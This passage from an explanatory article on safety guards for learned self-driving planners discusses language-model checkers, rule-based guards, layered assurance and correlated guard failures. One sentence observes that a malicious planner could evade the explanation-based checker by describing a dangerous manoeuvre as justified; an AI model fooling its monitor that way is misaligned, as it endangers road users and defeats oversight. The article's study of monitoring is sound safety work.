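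The checker still did better than a simple rule that raised an alarm whenever another road user was within the area the car could reach in two seconds. That rule flagged four of the nine unsafe paths and raised 33 false alarms. Yu and colleagues caution that the rule was only a reference point, and that there may be better checkers that do not use the explanation.

The best checker missed two unsafe paths. Both agreed with their explanations, so even a perfect comparison of path and explanation would have missed them. This weakness is inherent in the method because one perception error can affect both Alpamayo's explanation and its path, and the checker receives no camera images or obstacle positions that could reveal the error. A malicious planner could pass every check by describing its dangerous manoeuvre as if it were justified.

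Leaving out the unreliable explanations also makes the results look better than they would be on the road. Of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set of 150 pairs, eight came with unreliable explanations. A working checker would first have to detect such explanations automatically. Yu and colleagues did this by hand and leave automatic detection to future work.

Speed is another problem. Alpamayo produces a new path ten times a second, but the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds to check one, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 75 metres. A faster model, Jev 1.14, took about a tenth of a second and also caught seven of the nine unsafe paths, but it raised false alarms on 38 of the 91 safe ones. Yu and colleagues could not time Opus 5.5. They also note that one person labelled most of the pairs, that they studied only one driving model in one simulator, and that they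 did not test whether acting on the alarms would make the car safer.

### Guarding a learned guard

Engineers can keep the checker simple by writing its rules by hand and using learning only for perception. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that takes scene information from the learned driver, applies explicit traffic-safety rules and replaces an unsafe command with the nearest permitted one. Engineers can inspect these rules, but the guard still depends on the learned driver's perception being correct.

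Another response is to accept a learned checker and put further protection behind it. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) allow a guard to use AI, because perception is difficult without it, as long as the guard is diverse from the system it protects. They want an architecture in which no single failure can cause an accident. Their earlier work proposes a hierarchy of progressively less complex systems, some of which are conventionally engineered to a high level of assurance. The extra, possibly learned layer they suggested between a car's planner and its simple checker fits this scheme.

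Bloomfield and Rushby also call for AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Marques and colleagues' checker falls far short of this. In their test, SimLingo's path was unsafe in 16 per cent of frames, while the Qwen checker made the wrong alarm decision in 45 per cent. The comparison is slightly unfair, because most of the checker's errors were false interventions, which its designers had deliberately accepted to reduce misses. But the test shows that a learned checker can catch most of a planner's dangerous errors and still be wrong more often than the planner.

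McDermid and colleagues address the same problem in a white paper on AI "guardrails", announced in University of York's *New white paper* (2024). They draw on safety engineering, where a physical barrier around a machine is preferable to a sign that warns people about it. They rank engineered controls outside the AI system first. For a car, such a control might be a speed limiter that the planner cannot change, and a learned checker would rank below it.

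The same arguments apply to language models, where simple checkers are harder to find. Bloomfield and Rushby think that a system built around a language model cannot be dependable without external checks, because training does not remove all harmful outputs. Conventional software can check some answers, and running several copies of the model with slightly different inputs can reveal problems such as bias. For many office tasks, however, nobody can specify a correct answer in advance, so the checker will probably need to use AI too.

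McDermid and colleagues warn that if the same language model acts as both doer and guard, the two may fail together. An instruction that misleads the model when it writes an answer may also mislead it when it judges that answer. A doer and checker that share perception have the same problem, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby insist on diversity.

### What the last layer still has to catch

Adding a learned guard seems to make the last guard's task easier. Suppose the illustrative planner produces one unsafe path in a thousand hours, and a learned guard misses one in ten unsafe paths. If the last guard's misses are independent of the learned guard's, the last guard can miss one in 10,000 of the unsafe paths that reach it, instead of one in 100,000, and still meet the target of 10⁻⁸ per hour. This assumes that every rejection leads to a safe outcome.

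The assumption that two guards fail independently is hard to justify, and conformal calibration does not ensure it. Suppose the learned guard misses every unsafe path in fog, where a tenth of them occur, and catches all the others. A lidar guard behind it misses one unsafe path in a hundred in fog and none in clear weather. Together they miss one unsafe path in 1,000, the same as the lidar guard would miss alone. Multiplying their overall miss rates, 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent, would give one in 10,000.

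Engineers could avoid assuming independence by calibrating the learned guard only on unsafe paths that the last guard accepts. The bound would then apply directly to those paths. But the better the last guard is, the fewer such paths there are to collect.

ISO 26262 gives no credit for a learned guard rated QM, because the ASIL D element must still meet the whole requirement alone. The last guard therefore bears the full burden for any hazard it can recognise.

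The learned guard must catch any hazards that fall outside the last guard's definition of unsafe. A simple lidar guard can detect a wall, but it may not recognise that a cyclist is about to turn into the car's path. If 1 per cent of the planner's unsafe paths are of this kind and the learned guard misses a tenth of them, they cause one harmful event in a million hours, a hundred times the target rate. To meet the target, the learned guard could miss no more than one in a thousand of these paths, even if the last guard caught everything else. Its designers would then need good evidence that a neural network is reliable, which the doer/checker pattern was supposed to make unnecessary.

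A learned guard that responds early and gently can still reduce the number of emergency stops, but its false interventions add to those of the last guard. If it rejected half of all safe paths, as in the CARLA tests, even gentle responses would make the car drive very slowly.

In line with the York ranking, designers can also restrict the car so that the last guard has less to handle. *Perception Simplex* would limit the example car to about 44 km/h. This limit requires no judgement from a neural network, but it would keep the car off motorways.
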